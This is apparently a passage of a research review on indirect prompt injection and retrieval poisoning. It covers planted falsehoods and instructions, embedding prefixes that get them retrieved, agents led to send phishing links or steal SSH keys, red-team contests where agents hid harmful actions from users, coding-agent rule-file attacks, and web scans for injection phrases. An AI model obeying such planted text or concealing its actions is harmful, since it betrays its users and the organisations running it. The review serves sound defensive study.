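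The attacker has to know the correct answer in order to dispute it. Zhang and colleagues consider this realistic because an attacker can ask the system the question before planting any text. That works for a public chatbot, but an outsider usually can't question a company's internal assistant and would have to find the real address or account number some other way.

A single planted text would be much more useful to an attacker if it also changed the answers to related questions. Zhang and colleagues claim that one of their two versions does this, the one in which a language model rewrites the planted text as a coherent statement. In their example, the text says that we live in the 19th century. The simpler version can mislead a system when it is asked which century it is, but the system still answers correctly when asked whether we live in the 19th century. The rewritten version is supposed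 to change both answers, but the study reports no success rate for related questions.

Its closest test used reworded versions of the original questions. The success rate with the rewritten text fell from 95% to 90% on Natural Questions, from 97% to 96% on HotpotQA, and from 96% to 79% on MS MARCO. The simpler version lost a similar amount in each case, so the test provides little evidence that the rewriting helps. The attack still works fairly well when a question is reworded, but because the answer stays the same, the test can't show whether a false claim about one fact also affects answers to questions about other facts.

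### Retrieving an instruction unrelated to the question

Planted instructions are harder to get retrieved than planted falsehoods. An instruction to run a script doesn't resemble a question about train fares the way a false claim about fares does. Chang and colleagues tried to get natural queries to retrieve an arbitrary instruction.

The problem can be stated exactly. Let q be the query, p the planted text and E the embedding model. Let s(q, k) be the cosine similarity between the query and the k-th best legitimate document. The search passes the planted text to the model if

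cos(E(q), E(p)) > s(q, k)

In the earlier example with k = 2, document B set this threshold at 0.60. A real attacker can't calculate the threshold without reading the store, so the best plan is to maximize the score. Chang and colleagues prove that finding wording that satisfies the inequality is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. This gives defenders little protection, because the attacker needs only wording that scores high enough, not the best possible wording.

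The researchers used 11 document collections from BEIR, a standard set of search tests covering subjects such as medicine, finance and fact-checking. They took 100 queries from each collection and planted a single text for each query. The text contained an instruction for the model to give a fixed answer whatever the question. When the researchers added nothing else to the text, the search never returned it among the top five results in any collection.

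That result applies to instructions unrelated to the query. In a separate test, Chang and colleagues planted false claims about the subject of the query, again with nothing added to help retrieval. The search returned them for 56% of queries on Natural Questions, 46% on MS MARCO and 100% on HotpotQA. The two tests used different embedding models, so they aren't perfectly comparable, but the gap is too large to ignore. Planted misinformation can be harmful even when it is unoptimised, because searches do find it.

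Chang and colleagues then added a short prefix to the instruction. They found the prefix by querying the embedding service, without access to the embedding model's parameters or to the documents. With a ten-token prefix, the search returned the planted text for an average of 94% of queries. The rate was 100% on five of the collections and between 97% and 100% on three more. It was lower on TREC-COVID (88%), ArguAna (78%) and MS MARCO (74%). Longer prefixes raised the rate on ArguAna and MS MARCO above 80%, and sometimes above 90%.

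The threshold s(q, 5), which is the score of the fifth-best legitimate document, explains these differences better than the size of the collection. On NFCorpus, a medical collection where the attack always worked, the threshold averaged about 0.64. On MS MARCO it averaged 0.75 for the queries where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed. Size does not explain the differences, because the attack's success rate was 99.8% on FEVER, which has 5.4 million documents compared with 8.8 million in MS MARCO.

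A large store therefore makes an attack on a question harder only if several of its documents closely match that question. On this evidence, a company with five clear pages about expense claims is harder to attack on that subject than one with a single vague page and a million documents about other things. Writing good documentation for the most important questions, such as how to pay a supplier, could make an attack somewhat harder. The study did not test this as a defence, and 74% is still a high rate for the attacker's worst case.

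The study's abstract reports near-100% retrieval across 11 benchmarks and 8 embedding models, but the researchers compared all eight models on only one benchmark, FiQA, which contains questions about finance. The attack worked on every model, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba, and larger models were no safer. But FiQA was one of the easier benchmarks for the attacker, so the comparison doesn't establish how the commercial models would perform on MS MARCO, where a quarter of the attacks failed against the default model.

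Preparing a prefix cost $0.21 per target query with the OpenAI or Voyage model and at most $0.76 with Alibaba's. As with Zenity's separate copy of Copilot, the victim sees none of this work, because the attacker sends the requests to the embedding provider from their own account.

A prefix also remains partly effective when the attacker changes the instruction that follows it. When Chang and colleagues attached one prefix to texts it had not been made for, each text's similarity to the query rose, in some cases from about −0.1 to 0.76. If a defender blocked a known malicious instruction, the attacker could therefore reuse the prefix with a new one.

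### From retrieval to action

Chang and colleagues also tested whether systems acted on the planted text after retrieving it, so the same text had to succeed at both steps. In a plain RAG system, one planted text made most of the 11 language models tested give the fixed answer to nearly every question. The models were all open, and the largest had 32 billion parameters.

The agent experiments used emails from Enron, the American energy company whose staff correspondence became public after its collapse. The researchers chose an employee with more than 50 sent and 50 received emails and had Claude Sonnet 4 write ten questions that this person might often ask. They planted one malicious email for each question and ran every test five times. The agents could search the mailbox, send email, list contacts and run code.

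The table gives the results for the version of the attack whose emails matched the queries most closely. In every row, the search returned the planted email at least 98% of the time.

| What the planted email was meant to cause | Success with GPT-4o | Success with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed answer to the user's question | 16% | 4% |
| A phishing link in an email the agent was writing | 84% | 74% |
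| A copy of the malicious instructions in that email | 18% | 64% |
| A phishing link sent to all the user's contacts | 98% | 84% |
| Theft of a key file, with one agent | 2% | 22% |
| Theft of a key file, with several agents | 80% | 36% |

Success ranged from 2% to 98%, although the retrieval rate was almost constant. Chang and colleagues call retrieval the decisive bottleneck, and an instruction with no prefix indeed never reached the model. With the prefix, the result depended on what the email asked for and how the developers had arranged the agents. GPT-4o would email every contact but seldom ran a suspicious script. In one published log from the fixed-answer test, the agent found the planted email, reported that it contained instructions about which documents to trust, and declined to give figures on that basis.

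The study's most striking result is the theft of SSH keys, which are files that let their holder log in to other computers. A stolen key can give an attacker access to a company's servers. In the system with several agents, the success rate was over 80% according to the abstract, but the detailed results give an average of 80%, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points across the five runs. No real keys were at risk, because the script read a test file in the folder where such keys are kept and sent it to an address on the same machine.

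The researchers attribute the jump from 2% to 80% to each agent seeing only part of the task. One agent reads the email and passes on the script, and another runs it without seeing the email or the user's request. The script then appears to come from a trusted agent. This is plausible, and it would be a serious weakness in a common design. But the researchers also adapted the malicious instructions for the system with several agents, which may explain part of the increase. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the increase was only from 22% to 36%.

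These success rates shouldn't be applied to current agents, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and developers have since trained newer models to resist instructions in retrieved text. The retrieval rates are likely to stay relevant for longer. They depend on the embedding model and the documents, so training the language model to be more cautious doesn't stop the planted email from entering its context window.

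### What the attacker has to know

In all three studies, the attacker knew the question and prepared a text for it. Many of the questions came from real people's searches, on Google for Natural Questions and on Bing for MS MARCO, but the attacker did not have to predict them. In the Enron tests, Claude generated the questions from the victim's emails, which an outside attacker would not have read.

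The attacker doesn't need to know the exact wording of the user's question. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the target questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 91–99% to 79–93%. Chang and colleagues found that rephrasing reduced retrieval by less than 10% on most collections. Agents also rephrase questions before searching. In one Enron test, the user asked how many deal discrepancies occurred each day and which types were most common, and the agent searched for "deal discrepancies report". The planted emails still came up almost every time.

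This rewriting reduced retrieval more for a less precise method, which repeated the user's question in front of the malicious instructions in the planted email. The search returned that email only 56% of the time in one of the GPT-4o tests. PoisonedRAG also did worse against an agent that wrote its own searches, with success rates of 72%, 58% and 52% on the three question sets. Zou and colleagues did not establish how much of that drop came from the rewritten searches rather than the agent's longer reasoning.

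An attacker therefore mainly needs to predict what subjects users will ask about. Suppose a company's staff ask their assistant 1,000 questions in a week, and five are about train fares. A planted text that reaches the model for all five has a retrieval rate of 100% as laboratory experiments measure it, but it affects only 0.5% of the week's questions. For an attacker who wants to redirect one large payment, a single question about a supplier's bank details may be enough. An attacker who wants to influence everything the assistant does would need texts on many subjects, and each additional text gives the company another chance to notice the attack.

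Knowing the embedding model matters much more for planted instructions than for planted falsehoods. PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG worked with three different retrievers without access to any of them, because their texts were about the subject of the question. The prefixes made by Chang and colleagues transferred less well between models. Prefixes made with Alibaba's smallest Qwen model got the text retrieved only 10% of the time when the target used OpenAI's model, while those made with OpenAI's model averaged 74% across the models tested. Chang and colleagues conclude that an attacker probably needs to know the target's embedding model or make a good guess.

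Keeping the embedding model secret may help a little, but attackers can guess from a limited number of popular ones. Some products also use a publicly available model by default. Zou and colleagues cite ChatRTX, a document assistant from NVIDIA.

Finally, the attacker must be able to write to the collection. All three studies insert the text directly, so none of them estimates P(indexed). Assuming this access is more reasonable for a mailbox, since anyone can send an email, than for a company wiki that only staff can edit. For Wikipedia, Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents, though volunteers may reverse such edits before a system indexes them.

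Direct insertion also kept every planted text whole in the experiments. If indexing software splits a planted text, the part that matches the question may end up in one passage and the malicious part in another.

### Keyword search, reranking and web search engines

Many systems use other search methods alongside embeddings. Keyword search scores a document by the words it shares with the query, giving more weight to rare words. Hybrid search combines this score with an embedding score. A reranker is another model that reads the query together with each of the top candidates and reorders them. Chang and colleagues tested none of these, but acknowledge that hybrid search and reranking might reduce the attack's success.

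There is reason to expect some reduction, because the study's prefix exploits the way an embedding model turns text into numbers, and a keyword score is calculated differently. A reranker might also give a low score to an instruction to run a script, since it does not answer a question about broker fees. But in the one example where the study prints both a prefix and its question, the two share several words, so the text could score reasonably well on keywords too, though one example is not enough to estimate how well.

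Planted falsehoods are likely to survive these changes better than planted instructions, because they are about the subject and so can pass a check for relevance. Zou and colleagues used PoisonedRAG to attack CRAG, a RAG design in which a small model assesses the quality of the retrieved texts, including their relevance to the question. The attack still succeeded in 74–78% of cases, compared with 91–99% against the basic system.

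Results from these experiments transfer least well to web search engines. The documents in MS MARCO came from Bing, but the researchers searched them with embedding models rather than Bing's own ranking. A commercial engine also considers signals that wording alone can't control, such as links from other sites. An attacker would need to influence those signals too, as criminals who manipulate search rankings already do, or publish on a site that the engine already ranks highly. The $0.21 covers only the wording, so it is a poor guide to the cost of getting a page in front of an agent that searches the open web.

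## Experiments on getting agents to obey planted text

Planted text can reach an agent's context window without the model acting on it, as often happened in Chang and colleagues' tests on the Enron emails. Most researchers study the model's response in isolation, by placing an instruction where the agent is certain to read it. Attack success rates in these tests range from zero to over 90%, largely because the tests differ in how hard the attacker can try and what counts as success.

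### The usual test

In a typical test, an agent gets an ordinary task, such as summarising messages or paying a bill, and one of its tools returns text containing the attacker's instruction. Software then checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. A good test also checks whether the agent finished the user's task, because an agent that refused every task would resist every attack but be useless.

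Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo, a set of tests of whether agents obey planted text, in 2024, and it is still in use. It simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, according to *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026).

AgentDojo puts the attacker's text in places the agent reads as it works, so the resulting attack success rate estimates only the probability that an agent acts on planted text after retrieving it.

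### Fixed and refined prompts

An attacker who can test prompts in private can improve them before using them. In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They compared the fixed prompts that come with AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another 2024 benchmark, with prompts that a language model revised after each failed attempt. They used 510 cases from AgentDojo and 248 from InjecAgent, with four models released in 2026. The table gives the attack success rates.

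| Model | AgentDojo, fixed | AgentDojo, refined | InjecAgent, fixed | InjecAgent, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 11.6% | 17.5% | 0.0% | 33.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 26.5% | 2.0% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3% | 32.4% | 3.6% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9% | 47.8% | 3.2% | 90.3% |

A developer who ran only InjecAgent's fixed prompts would conclude that all four models were nearly immune. Refined prompts succeeded in between a third and nine-tenths of the same cases. One possible reason is that once a benchmark is public, developers can train their models to refuse its prompts. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

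Part of the improvement may come from extra attempts rather than better wording, because the refinement stopped at the first success and a prompt that worked once might fail the next time. Refining at all also seems to matter more than the particular method. On InjecAgent, AgentVigil, an earlier automated method, did about as well against MiniMax and DeepSeek, and far better than the fixed prompts against the other two models.

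The rates in the table include attacks that stopped the agent from doing its user's job, which a user would probably notice. When the agent also had to complete the user's task, the refined prompts' success rate on AgentDojo fell from 47.8% to 28.8% for DeepSeek and from 32.4% to 12.2% for Qwen. Switching on one of AgentDojo's optional defences cut the refined prompts' success rate against DeepSeek to between 0.4% and 18.8%. Under the most effective defence, which isolated tool calls from untrusted content, refined prompts did no better than fixed ones.

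Chen and colleagues also report that refinement raised full success in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from one of nine targets to five. However, they ran Claude Code with MiniMax-M2.1 instead of an Anthropic model and set it to approve every permission request automatically. The result shows that refinement can help against a commercial agent's software in a permissive setting, but it provides no evidence about how Anthropic's models respond.

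To learn why some planted instructions work, the researchers examined 90 attacks on Qwen3.5-27B. They measured attention, which is how heavily a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. In a band of middle-to-late layers, the model gave more attention to planted instructions that succeeded than to those that failed. Blocking this attention stopped 9 of 28 successful attacks, compared with 4 when it was blocked in earlier layers and 3 in later layers. Attention in that band is at most part of the explanation, since 19 attacks still worked and the samples are small. The model was also confident both when it obeyed and when it refused, and uncertain mainly when it partly complied. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a threshold, which would mean that a small revision to the planted text could turn a refusal into obedience.

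Newer automated attacks can succeed much more often than older ones. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on tasks involving email, GitHub and Slack. Their attack succeeded 61.4% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for another automated attack that received the same feedback and 30.0% for AgentVigil. A defender who tested these agents only with AgentVigil would have measured about half the newer attack's success rate.

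Both studies let the attacker run drafts against the target agent and see which tools it called. Zenity had a similar advantage when it refined its email on a separate copy of Copilot. An outsider usually can't copy an agent that a company built for itself, with private tools and instructions, so these rates may overstate the risk to such an agent.

### Public competitions

Automated methods cover only the kinds of attack their designers thought of, so developers and government institutes also sponsor contests in which people attack agents for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model repeatedly produced every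 behaviour that participants were asked to cause.

Indirect injection succeeded in 27.1% of sessions in that contest, and direct injection in 5.7%. This suggests that models are more likely to follow malicious instructions planted in a document than those given by a user. But participants chose which kind of attack to use and where, so the two groups of attempts may have differed in other ways.

A second contest, in late 2025, covered only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final reply. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages, and the planted email has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline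 as read and leave it out of the summary.

Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest rate, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest. Agents using ordinary tools were the most vulnerable (4.8%), followed by agents operating a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Gray Swan hid the models' names so participants couldn't pick targets by reputation. More capable models were not reliably safer. Attack success rates correlated only weakly with models' scores on a hard science test (−0.31), and the correlation was not statistically significant. The developer's training seemed to matter more than capability.

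For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The growth should have slowed if participants had been exhausting a small set of weaknesses.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan repeated the contest several times up to August 2026. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty for attacks on production agent software. The earlier contests put the planted text into a prepared conversation, so the bounty could provide better evidence about the products people use.

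### Why the rates differ

The choice of denominator can change an attack success rate several times over. In the first contest, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, but the published overall rate is 12.7% because the researchers divided by user sessions instead. In the second contest, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts, yet participants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the results, or 35%. Buyers comparing products need to know which of these figures each developer is quoting.

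The reported success rate also depends on what counts as success. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those its final reply also met the required conditions, such as concealing the attack. The published 8.5% counts only attempts that met both criteria. The 16% figure is more relevant to a company whose agent can send money, because a payment does damage whether or not the agent mentions it.

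Contest participants also knew much more than most attackers would. They saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn. That is reasonable given what participants knew, but the 0.5% also counts every failed draft, and a real attacker would send only the draft that worked.

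Newer models tend to resist attacks better, though it is hard to measure by how much. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and reran them against the contest's models and two others. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison favours the newer model, because participants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro.

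The reruns also show that a text's success on other models depends on which model the attacker tested it on. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model the victim uses is therefore better off with a text that has already worked on a robust model.

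All these differences also affect developers' own figures. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7, a published safety document, the model blocked 88% of injections on an internal benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the most robust models in the 2025 contest, yet participants still broke it on every target behaviour. Both results can be correct, because the first is the share of a chosen set of attacks that failed, while the second means that people with a month to try eventually found an attack that worked for each behaviour.

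Maloyan and Namiot expect that attacks adapted to Claude 3.7 would lower the 88%, but they did not measure this. Subtracting the 88% from 100% gives 12%, which can't be compared with the 0.5% failure rate for Claude Opus 4.5 to measure Anthropic's progress, because the attacks, the attackers and the denominators were all different. The second contest compares developers more fairly because participants attacked their models under the same rules, though some of those developers sponsored it, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta staff are among the paper's authors.

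### What repeated attempts add

A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

At 0.5% per attempt, the figure is 39%. At 8.5%, ten attempts are enough to reach 59%.

The contest data show that real attempts don't all have the same independent chance of success. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, an average of roughly 324 for each of the 37 scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, all 324 would fail in a given scenario with probability 0.995³²⁴, or about 20%, and about seven scenarios would remain unbroken, but 24 did. Uneven effort across scenarios may explain some of the difference, but attempts were probably also much more likely to succeed in some scenarios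 than in others.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that an agent always obeys the planted text in 1% of scenarios and never in the rest. The attack's average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts in one randomly chosen scenario still have only a 1% chance of succeeding at least once. The 63% figure applies only if each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success.

Assuming that attempts are independent can also understate the risk, because people learn from failures and a later attempt may have a better chance than the first. Variety also helps the attacker. Gray Swan and its partners collected 4,700 successful attacks from the 2025 contest, more than 100 per scenario on average, and tried them on 19 models. One query was enough to break each model in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten queries broke most models in nearly all of them. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, ten independent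 attempts would have an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰), which is roughly in line with this result. But each attack had already worked at least once, so the result doesn't apply to untested drafts.

An attacker with a copy of the agent can test most planted texts before involving the victim, discard the failures, and send only one that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude or GPT models they had originally broken, at least half worked again. A success rate of 0.5% per attempt therefore measures how hard it is to find a working text. Once found, that text may work about half the time under the same conditions. The rate is probably lower against a real victim, whose conversation and tools will differ from those in the attacker's copy, but the contest did not measure how much lower.

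An attacker without a copy of the agent must experiment on the victim's own, as in the support-inbox case, and the defender may notice and block the attacker long before the hundredth attempt.

### Coding agents

Coding agents can run commands on a developer's computer, so obeying a planted instruction can do serious damage. Chu writes that Maloyan and colleagues evaluated Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor and found success rates of 50–80%. Chu appears to be referring to the paper by Maloyan and Namiot, but that paper reviews other people's research, and Maloyan and Namiot say they did not run replication experiments.

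Maloyan and Namiot give a range of 41–84% for attacks on coding editors, which comes from *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Liu and colleagues also mention 50–80% in their background section, but as the result of earlier research on general language-model tasks. Chu may have confused the two ranges. The 41–84% range is the better one to cite because it comes from an identifiable experiment.

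In one experiment, researchers planted instructions in rule files, which developers download to tell a coding editor how to work on a project. They wrote 314 attack texts covering 70 techniques from ATT&CK and tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot with models that included Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted an attack as successful if the editor ran its unauthorised command.

Two features of the test favoured the attacker. Liu and colleagues set the editors to run commands without asking for confirmation, which they say many developers also do. Editors are also meant to follow instructions in rule files, but not those in web pages, so a model trained to distrust tool results might obey a sentence in a rule file and ignore the same sentence on a web page. The high success rates are a good reason to check downloaded rule files, but they are a poor estimate of how often a coding agent would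 obey text planted in online documentation.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, tested more recent models with planted code instead of planted instructions. They added code that sends out a secret to copies of 20 real software projects, then asked OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, to carry out ordinary tasks. The attack succeeded if the secret reached a test server. In 1,920 runs, the result depended heavily on the task:

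| What the user asked for | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

When the user asks the agent to run the tests, it has to run the test files, and one of them contains the attacker's code, so no planted instruction has to override the user's. As with the false finance-office address in the train fare example, the assistant does its job properly with bad material. Running the tests was also the riskiest task in smaller trials with GPT-5.5, with another agent called OpenCode, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code.

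Users' own precautions gave limited protection. When the researchers gave the agent explicit security rules, it warned the user more often, but often after the code had run, and the attack success rate did not fall significantly. Very short, vague requests lowered the odds of a successful attack by about 29%. Zhu and colleagues give two conflicting explanations, that the agent did less work and that it explored the project more thoroughly, so the result gives developers no clear guidance on how to phrase their requests.

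### Sellers who instruct a shopper's agent

In the contests and benchmarks, the agent does something its user plainly wouldn't want. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a seller writes directions for the assistant into its own product's text. The assistant then recommends a real product with accurate facts, and the user decides whether to accept it. Because none of these actions is forbidden, a check for forbidden tool calls would find nothing wrong. The researchers therefore counted how often the user explicitly chose the seller's product, excluding tentative interest.

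The experiment included 144 cases for each of 18 combinations of three shopping environments and six models simulating users. In a third of the cases the product was better than its competitors, in a third it was comparable, and in a third it was worse and cost more. The added directions increased the product's share of choices in all 18 combinations.

The seller wrote its directions in advance, knowing nothing about the individual shopper. The assistant supplied the personal details from the shopper's requirements and history, which it was allowed to read. When the researchers replayed proposals with parts changed, a correct match between the product and the shopper's needs had more influence than extra detail. Keeping private information from the seller wouldn't prevent this attack, because the seller never needs to see it.

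In longer conversations, the seller's goal sometimes kept influencing the assistant's replies after the shopper objected, even when the shopper never accepted the product, so counting only final choices would miss this effect.

The experiment also starts at a late stage of shopping. Each case offered only three products, always including the seller's, which always met the shopper's basic requirements. On a real marketplace with thousands of listings, the seller would first have to get the assistant to consider its product.

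## What scans of the public web find

High success rates in laboratory tests don't show whether anyone puts prompt injections on real websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, April 2026) reports one of the first large searches for them, covering 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (named servers, such as a blog's domain). The search found 15,387 confirmed injections, of which only 13 were designed to steal data.

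### Searching for known phrases

Most of the pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers processed about half of its October 2025 snapshot. They collected typical injection phrases, such as those telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions, from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations. They then swapped in synonyms to expand the list to 3,963 phrases. They also searched Censys and Shodan, which scan internet addresses directly and so can find servers that no web page links to.

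Articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases that injections use, so a match isn't necessarily an injection. The researchers grouped similar matches, labelled recurring types in bulk, inspected representative pages in a browser, and reviewed the remaining cases one by one. They kept a match if the text served as an instruction to a model rather than as a quotation or explanation. They kept 15,387 of the 31,206 matches.

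The pass rate was 43% for Common Crawl but 99% for Censys and Shodan. This is partly because the researchers automatically accepted any match in an HTTP header, which is technical information that a server sends before a page. Headers supplied 7,887 of the confirmed injections, just over half. Accepting them is reasonable because a header is an unlikely place to discuss prompt injection, but it means that people judged the context of only the rest.

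Only the Common Crawl results can be used to estimate prevalence, because Censys and Shodan returned only matching pages. In Common Crawl, the researchers found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts. That is about 8 pages per million and one host in 87,000. An agent that read 1,000 randomly chosen Common Crawl pages a day would encounter an injection about once every four months.

Agents don't choose pages at random, and injection rates vary by site. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains and most concentrated on those ranked between 100,000 and 1 million. However, some popular sites in categories such as job listings and shopping had higher rates. An agent that screens job advertisements could therefore encounter injections more often than one that reads the news.

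### Who writes them, and where they put them

Site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl part. Another 17.6% were in material that outside contributors publish on someone else's platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and other user posts.

The breakdown is different when counted by host, with users' posts accounting for 81 of the 285 hosts, or 28%. An operator can put an injection on thousands of pages by adding one line to a site's configuration, while a commenter usually adds one injection at a time. The commenters are more like the attacker in the Slack AI demonstration, who planted text in a service that other people relied on.

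Operators also need much less preparation than Zenity did. They control the page, so they don't have to get their text into someone else's collection. If they want to affect every crawler that visits, they don't have to match a particular query either.

Khodayari and colleagues grouped injections that differed by only a few words into 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of cases. They interpret this repetition as a sign that the practice is becoming routine, but four of the ten most common templates each appeared on a single host, so individual sites account for much of the repetition.

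Another template appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts in the combined data, almost always once per host. One unusual header field has nearly the same distribution, with 1,022 injections on 1,017 hosts. The template and the header therefore probably come from the same deployment, and a single piece of server software or one operator's settings could explain half the hosts. Far fewer than 2,042 people may have independently decided to write an injection.

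About 70% of the injections were in places that browsers don't display, such as headers, comments in the page's source, and metadata. Another 2,703 were in the displayed part of a page but styled so that visitors wouldn't see them, and only 236 were visible.

Instructions that a web page doesn't display may not be deceptive. Site owners usually put messages to software in headers and metadata, and they have no reason to show human readers a notice meant for crawlers. Styling a sentence so that people can't see it looks more suspicious, but an employer might do this to catch automated job applications without confusing human applicants.

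### What the instructions ask for

The table lists the purposes the researchers inferred from the wording. One injection can have several purposes, so the counts add up to more than 15,387.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce useless or endless output |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Don't copy this page or train on it |
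| Identifying bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a given phrase in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Recommend, cite or praise this page |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or a secret key |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, and content protection and bot identification as defensive. Disruption and content protection often occur together. Since there are only 2,042 hosts, at least 1,617 must have both, which is 87% of the hosts with disruptive text. Many operators who tell a model to produce nonsense are probably trying to keep scrapers off their sites.

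These instructions still count as indirect prompt injection, because a website has no authority over a visitor's agent. They can also harm an ordinary user who only wants a summary. But the 15,387 figure is not a count of attacks alone, because it includes a photographer's objection to AI training as well as an attempt to steal a password.

The clearest attacks are a small part of the total. Besides the 13 attempts at data theft, 157 injections contained destructive commands, such as ones to delete files or database tables, and 48 promoted a job candidate to screening software. Reputation manipulation is more common and resembles the product text that Wang and colleagues tested. However, a third of the reputation injections tried to force citations, and these came from two hosts.

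### How models responded to them

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models would follow the injections. For each of 100 distinct injections, they asked 13 models to summarise a page where it had appeared. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials, and the researchers read every response.

| Format | What the model received | Followed the injection | Run failed |
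|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The page's text without its markup | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | The page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | An outline of the page as the browser rendered it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | The source code and the headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The highest rate of following the injection was 8%, for the three smallest models on plain text. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, followed it in five of 800 trials across all formats. In six trials, a model pointed out the malicious instruction but still followed it.

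The researchers attribute the difference between formats to markup, which shows where a sentence came from. In HTML, the model can see that an instruction is in a comment or an element that the browser hides. Converting the page to plain text can put the same instruction between two ordinary paragraphs, with nothing to distinguish it.

Failed runs account for some of the difference. HTML and raw responses are long and sometimes exceeded a model's context window, and the researchers counted those runs as trials in which the model didn't obey. Excluding them raises the HTML rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%, so failures probably don't explain most of the gap. The snapshots seldom failed, yet had the same low rate as HTML. Still, the trials don't separate the effect of structure from that of length, and one sentence may have less influence in a longer input.

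The plain-text figure might also be too low. Removing the markup normally removes comments too, and headers are not part of the page's text, so some of the 100 injections may never have reached the model. Khodayari and colleagues don't report how many survived the conversion, so the 3.9% doesn't separate instructions that models ignored from instructions they may not have received.

A later study, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), examined pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Automatic filters flagged 1.09 million of the pages, and language models judged that 58,036 of those contained an injection. The study doesn't give the total number of pages the agent read, so the prevalence of injections can't be calculated. It does show that injections reach agents in ordinary use, which a web archive can't show.

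The researchers then planted the original injections, unchanged, in rewritten versions of the pages and gave seven agents tasks on those pages. The injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. Injections that the researchers revised for a particular agent succeeded far more often. The low rates therefore apply to the injections people have put on websites so far, most of which they probably never tested against the agents that read them. These rates don't show how well the agents would resist an attacker who prepares carefully.

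### Google's trend and Forcepoint's ten cases

Google also searched several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, each containing 2–3 billion pages. Software looked for common injection phrases, Google's Gemini model judged the purpose of each match, and people reviewed the results. In April 2026, Google reported on its security blog that it had found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, and attempts to promote businesses or keep AI agents away. It also found a small number of attempts at data theft and some commands to delete a user's files.

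These categories are much like those of Khodayari and colleagues, which is some evidence that the classification is sound. But both teams searched the same archive for similar phrases, so their agreement isn't independent evidence about parts of the web that the archive omits or injections that use other words.

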